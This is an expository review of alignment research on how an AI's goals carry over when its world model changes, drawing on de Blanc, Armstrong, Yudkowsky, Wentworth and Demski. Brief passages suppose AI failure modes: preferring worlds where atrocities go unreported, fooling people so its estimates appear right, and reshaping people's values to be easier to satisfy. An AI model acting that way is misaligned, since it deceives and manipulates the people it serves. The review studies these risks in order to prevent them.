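### De Blanc's two corridors

De Blanc looked for a way to carry a goal from one model to another automatically. The agent has an old model O₀, a more accurate new model O₁, and a utility function U that applies only to the states of O₀. Suppose that a map φ converts each state s of the new model into a probability distribution over the old states. The agent can then evaluate s by averaging the old utilities:

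U₁(s) = Σ φ(i | s) × U(i)

where the sum runs over the old states i.

The hard part is choosing φ. The labels on the states are no help, so de Blanc used only the models' predictions. He also introduced a second map from the old states to the new ones, which he called φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. Let T^x stand for a model's table of the probabilities of moving between states after action x, and A for its table of sensor probabilities. Good maps should come close to satisfying these conditions:

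φ⁻¹ T₀^x φ ≈ T₁^x and φ T₁^x φ⁻¹ ≈ T₀^x

A₀ φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀

The expression φ⁻¹ T₀^x φ, read from right to left, translates a new state into the old model, takes the action there, and translates the result back. The result should be nearly the same as taking the action directly in the new model. The condition next to it requires the same in the opposite direction, and the bottom two require translated states to produce the right sensor readings.

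De Blanc measured the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is a model's own prediction and q is the prediction made through the translation. It is zero when the two agree. His program adjusted the maps to reduce the total over all states and actions. (The paper's printed formula multiplies sensor tables of incompatible sizes, so the conditions above follow its text instead.)

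In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for square 4 and 0 for the others. Then it learns the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc's program started from random maps and kept small changes that improved the fit. It reached several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

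| New square | Old square 1 | Old square 2 | Old square 3 | Old square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new utilities are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent walks to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would want.

The fit is far from perfect in the middle of the corridor. Suppose the agent steps right from new square 3. The new model predicts that it will arrive at new square 4. In the detour, new square 3 becomes old square 2 or 3 with roughly equal probability, so the step leads to old square 3 (with probability 0.503) or old square 4. The map φ⁻¹ then sends old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 0.715. The detour therefore gives new square 4 a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715, or about 0.36, and gives new square 5 a probability of 0.496. De Blanc's remark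 that translating to the other model and back nearly recovers the original information is true for the two ends of the corridor, but the middle square comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

The method can also assign utilities that the old goal doesn't determine. If the agent's goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares, it would give a utility of 1 to new square 4 and about 0.5 to new square 3, the middle square. Nothing in the old goal implies that the middle square is half as good, so that number comes entirely from the search for the best fit.

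De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. If the old model had 20 yes-or-no variables and the new one had 21, φ would need 2²⁰ × 2²¹ numbers, or about two trillion. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors, actions and time steps. He hoped that programmers could define a utility function for one model they understood, then translate it to a family of possible models before switching the agent on.

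The diamond machine would have difficulties besides a larger model. The method uses only sensor readings and responses to actions, so if these were the same for a diamond and a perfect glass copy, a map that swapped the two would fit as well as the correct one. The map also has to send every new state somewhere, so it gives an answer even if the old model was about something that doesn't exist. A poor overall fit might serve as a warning, but de Blanc doesn't propose a threshold.

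### When one concept becomes several

Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for a change of model that leaves a concept or goal undefined or ambiguous. His *"Generalised" models* lists examples from physics, which moved from Aristotle's elements and natural motions to Newton's forces, then to curved space-time and the mathematics of quantum theory. Moral concepts can splinter too, and he cites the belief that honour is vital. His example of strong but underdefined preferences is a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, who could no longer satisfy all of these loyalties at once after Yugoslavia broke up.

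In Armstrong's formal version, a model consists of a set of features F, the environments E in which it applies, and a probability distribution Q that predicts some features from others. A refined model has a map q from some of its environments onto those of the old model. For example, the ideal gas law describes a gas by its pressure, volume, temperature and amount. Van der Waals's law also includes the space the molecules take up, which varies between gases. The old description "a litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" therefore corresponds to several descriptions in the new model, such as a litre of nitrogen or a litre of oxygen under those conditions.

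The function q maps each new environment e* that has a counterpart in the old model to exactly one old environment. A reward R then carries over to the new environment through the formula R*(e*) = R(q(e*)). This resembles de Blanc's method, except that q picks only one old environment for each new one. R* is undefined in new environments that have no counterpart, and the goal can splinter there.

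Suppose a factory handles "rubes", which are smooth red cubes that don't glow, and "bleggs", which are furry blue eggs that do. A machine's first model records only colour, and its reward is the number of red objects. Its next model also records shape, texture and glow. The machine could define its reward in the new model by counting red objects, cubes, smooth objects or objects that don't glow, or by using any weighted mix of these counts whose weights add up to 1. All of these give the same reward for every rube and blegg. But a furry red cube that doesn't glow is worth 1 if the machine counts by colour, 0 if it counts by texture, and 0.75 if it uses an equal mix of the four.

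We can always invent rules like "count every red object except this one", so under a strict definition almost any new object would splinter every goal. Armstrong therefore compares only "natural" versions of the reward, meaning those that are simple to state. He leaves open exactly how to measure simplicity, and Lewis's appeal to natural properties has the same weakness.

The order in which the machine learns can hide an ambiguity. In training, every red object was also a cube, so the machine's owner might have used "rube" to mean either a red object or a cube. If the machine met blue cubes while its model recorded only colour, it would decide that they weren't rubes, and the question would already seem settled when it later learned about shape. Armstrong recommends checking each new model directly against the training situation instead of against the previous model.

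He suggests that a machine could use splintering as a signal to act cautiously or ask a person. AIXI has no such signal, because it would move from classical to quantum physics by changing the weights of its programs, as it does after every other observation.

One commenter objected that Armstrong was combining different problems. A classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs, and has learned to distinguish them by colour, will fail on a white cat even though its model hasn't changed. Designers could keep such a classifier in familiar surroundings, whereas for a machine that revises its own model they might restrict how the model can change. Armstrong thought that solutions to one problem might help with the other. The distinction still matters for prevention, because a machine can splinter its own goal without meeting anything unfamiliar.

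### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Most carbon atoms have six protons and six neutrons, but carbon-14 atoms have eight neutrons. They are slightly heavier and form the same kinds of bond. A programmer who thought that atoms were indivisible couldn't have said whether carbon-14 counted as carbon. It does if the machine redefines carbon as "a nucleus with six protons", but it may not if the machine uses "a nucleus like those in ordinary diamonds". Carbon-14 also decays into nitrogen, losing half its atoms in about 5,700 years, so a diamond made of it would gradually stop being diamond. This might matter to someone who wanted the diamond to last forever, but probably not to someone who wanted it for an engagement ring.

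Yudkowsky compares this case to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People were used to valuing whole human minds. Once they learned that minds have parts, they could ask how much to value an animal with some of those parts. Chimpanzees have brains similar to ours, but with a smaller frontal cortex. They can plan and feel empathy, but they lack recursive language. We could know all of this and still not know how much to care about chimpanzees.

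Any new definition of "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities would determine whether chimpanzees count as persons. A definition that required recursive language would exclude them, while one that required only empathy and planning might include them. A machine that automatically redefined the concepts in its goals to fit a new model of the world could therefore settle a moral question as a side effect of what looked like a technical update.

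Yudkowsky suggests treating borderline cases as a separate part of the problem. A formula might first rebind "carbon" to at least carbon-12, then identify the doubtful cases and ask people about them. This seems sensible for diamonds but is riskier for "person", because a machine that counts only the clear cases as people until somebody answers could do terrible things to everyone else.

Whether a change of model threatens a person's goals depends partly on which belief changes. Some people doubt that such changes threaten goals at all, since students don't usually change their taste in art after learning quantum mechanics. *Ontological Crisis*, a wiki entry last edited in 2022, describes a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild their goals. Pärnpuu adds that such a person might keep helping the poor, but for reasons that no longer come from the Bible.

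Yudkowsky's account of human desires may explain why learning physics is usually less disruptive. Our desires evolved together with the brain's built-in ways of representing people, colours and places, and a physics student keeps using these representations. Someone who tries to picture a loved one as a cloud of atoms may feel that nothing matters, because the picture doesn't trigger the usual feelings. AIXI-atomic is similarly indifferent to diamonds made of quarks.

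### What if the person's model is wrong?

The owner's model may be the one that is wrong. Pärnpuu describes a "warrantless goal", such as an instruction to find the speaker's sister when the speaker has no sister. An AI with a perfect model of the world would have no one to find. *The Pointers Problem* argues that human values in general have this problem, because they depend on latent variables in people's own models of the world.

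Wentworth represents a person as an ideal agent with a causal model of the world. The agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility, E[u(X) | do(a)], where X stands for the variables in its model and do(a) means taking action a. Most of these variables are latents, like trees, cars and other people's happiness. The agent can calculate the expected value of u, but it may never find out its actual value.

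For example, suppose you pay a company to engrave your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. You wouldn't want anyone to remove the plaque before the launch, but you might never find out if they did. In a later review of his own post, Wentworth says this kind of case led him to the idea. While studying how companies assign credit and blame, he noticed that people sometimes can't tell what happened even in hindsight.

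People can also value things they never think about. Suppose your utility is a sum, f(X₁) + f(X₂) + …, with a term for each person in the world. If a decision affects only the third person, you can compare your options using f(X₃) alone. Programmers call this lazy evaluation, which means calculating a value only when it is needed. A small brain can therefore model a huge world and care about a stranger in Mumbai without ever working out how that stranger is doing.

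To help a person, an AI has to find what, if anything, these latents refer to. It could adopt the person's model, but it would also adopt their mistakes and predict the world badly. If it uses its own, better model, the inputs to the person's utility function may not be defined. Some latents clearly do correspond to something. Even an alien could notice that examining one tree helps to predict others, which is the idea behind natural latents. Other latents, such as a ghost, correspond to no such pattern.

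### How an AI could miss what people value

Wentworth describes several ways an AI could fail to find the right latents. In one, an AI might show someone pictures of possible worlds and ask which is best. Suppose one world contains a genocide in a distant country. The person will give that world a low rating if its pictures include a news report about mass graves, but won't notice the genocide if the pictures don't show it. From ratings like these, the AI could learn that people dislike reports of genocide, and then choose worlds in which genocides go unreported.

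The AI could ask people to rank its actions instead. This would work if people could predict all the consequences of each action, but they lack the time and their models of the world are often wrong. Sometimes their models can't represent the action at all. For example, someone from the Middle Ages couldn't meaningfully rank proposals for genetic engineering.

Watching what people do has a different limit. If nothing you do affects a certain stranger, your behaviour can't show how much you value that stranger's happiness, even if you are perfectly rational.

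Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) offers a partial answer in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron, whom he has never met, wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health. An AI could likewise infer one value from another. De Font-Reaulx calculates the value of an outcome as any value it has in itself plus the difference it makes to other valued outcomes. Suppose catching flu has a value of −100 to someone, and they believe a vaccine cuts their risk from 10% to 4%. The vaccine is then worth −4 − (−10), or 6, to them, even if they have never had a chance to get one.

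This works well for things people want as a means to something else. It helps less with the stranger, whom people may value for the stranger's own sake. An AI could generalise from how someone treats the people they do meet, but some people care deeply about their neighbours and very little about anyone else. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an AI should do about a value that rests on a false belief, such as that of a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless.

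Wentworth's last case is about mistaken models of the world. Jacob Steinhardt had warned that an AI with a faulty model could learn the wrong values, because the human's values are a latent variable in the AI's model. Wentworth thinks the problem is worse, because the inputs to those values are latent variables in the human's model, which may be faulty too. Designers can't choose the human's model, although they can improve the AI's.

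### Ghosts and depression

In his 2021 post on variations of the problem, Abram Demski made the ghost example harder by imagining a person whose whole morality depends on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors. The ghosts are their reason to be honest, to work hard and not to murder their relatives. If the person only valued the ghosts' happiness, the AI could apparently ignore the ghosts, since there are none.

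An AI could try to predict how this person's values would change if they learned the truth. But the person may not trust that change. They might say they would no longer know right from wrong, and that whatever they came to believe next could be a mistake. Demski concludes that they would need philosophical help to work out how to update, so accurately predicting their first reaction isn't enough.

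A commenter replied that most people's values don't depend on one belief in this way, and that someone who stops believing in ghosts usually goes on protecting their family. Another commenter preferred a smaller example, in which a person lights incense for the ghosts but may also like the smell or want to fit in with the neighbours. These motives are mixed together, so there may be no precise fact about what the person values for the AI to discover. Both comments make a total collapse seem unlikely, but if the second is right, the AI's task is harder, since it may have to help decide something the person never settled.

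Demski's own example is depression, which many psychologists think is a set of symptoms that reinforce each other, with no single hidden cause. Modeling it as a latent can still be convenient. With five yes-or-no symptoms, a table of the probabilities of every combination needs 31 numbers, while a model with one hidden yes-or-no cause needs only 11. Suppose people could understand only the simpler model and wanted to eliminate depression, while an AI understood all the links between the symptoms and had no latent for depression. The AI could do a lot of good, but it would first have to work out what people were asking for. It shouldn't just convince them they were cured, or go back to their cruder model.

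Wentworth suggests translating between the two models. Demski thinks this is close but not quite right, because there may be no good translation, and an AI shouldn't just use the best of several bad ones. He proposes that the AI use models that people believe track the things they care about. People might believe that a brilliant psychiatrist judges depression better than they do, and they could come to trust an AI in the same way. The AI's estimates should match the truth as people conceive of it. If they only had to match people's estimates, the AI could succeed by fooling people. The proposal explains why someone might reasonably defer to a better model, but it depends on people being able to tell which models deserve their trust.

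Demski also separates several related problems from this one. One is that people lack the brainpower to evaluate their own values fully, so somebody has to say what a better evaluation would be. Another is that behaviour doesn't determine values, even when everyone shares the same concepts. Armstrong showed that a person who wants something and chooses well can behave exactly like one who wants the opposite and chooses as badly as possible, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the second explanation.

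An AI might also change people's values to ones that are easier to satisfy. One proposal is to have it plan as if it couldn't influence those values. Demski gives the example of Sally, the AI's creator, and Ben, who is in the same room and equally easy to persuade. If the AI ignores its influence on Sally but not on Ben, it will expect them to react differently to the same words, and its plans may make no sense.

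### Reviews of the pointers problem and the posts of 2026

One reviewer, in comments published with *The Pointers Problem*, considers the question important but not very new. The reviewer sees it as close to de Blanc's, except that the translation is from a person to an AI instead of from an agent's old model to its new one. The reviewer's main criticism is that Wentworth treats the person's model as fixed. People learn, so their current model is better understood as a starting point that covers many possible worlds.

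The reviewer sketches such an agent. Its basic model has fixed states and rewards but leaves much of how the world works unspecified. Each hypothesis about the world comes with a map ι from its own states to the basic ones, so the reward for a state s is r(ι(s)). This is the same operation as de Blanc's, except that the map is part of the hypothesis from the start. The agent could therefore have a goal about latents before it knew which hypothesis was true.

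The basic model would have to be fairly loose. If it required atoms to be indivisible, for example, the agent could end up like AIXI-atomic. The reviewer also acknowledges that hypotheses that predict the same observations may imply different rewards, and the proposal doesn't cover what an agent could learn in that case.

Several posts returned to the subject in 2026. In June, *A Test Suite for Concepts* argued that the research on natural latents had too few good examples and connected them only loosely to the mathematics. In August, Gunnar Zarncke compared research programmes with the problems they address in *The open problems of the AI alignment field and their cruxes* (2026). He separated the pointers problem from what he calls value referents, the question of whether "who or what values apply to" survives a change of representation. He found little work on value referents, or on whether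 a goal survives when a system rebuilds its world model.

These gaps are weak evidence of neglect. Zarncke says they could come from differences in terminology or errors in his classification, and he revised the comparison on 22 August after readers commented. He also used an AI model to help write parts of the argument in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A commenter found that one theorem, apparently about debates between AIs, was a trivial statement about whole numbers, and Zarncke agreed that its name was misleading. He entered the main claims connecting the open problems as assumptions, so the code doesn't prove them.

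*The Pointer Resolution Problem* considers how to answer someone who asks about souls. You could explain that the word doesn't refer to what they care about, and talk about moral status instead. Or you could answer "yes" or "no" to the question you think they meant, and explain more if they want to know. People probably use this second approach for most outdated concepts in conversation, but it requires already knowing what the other person cares about.

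Commenters on *The Pointer Resolution Problem* disagreed about how often such corrections will be needed. One argued that scientific revolutions have become rarer over the past century even though the number of scientists has grown, which suggests that our present concepts fit much of the world fairly well. Another replied that we can test only a model's predictions, not directly measure whether its concepts fit. A slowdown is some reason for optimism, but it would also occur if the remaining mistakes were in latents that don't affect anything we can currently observe.
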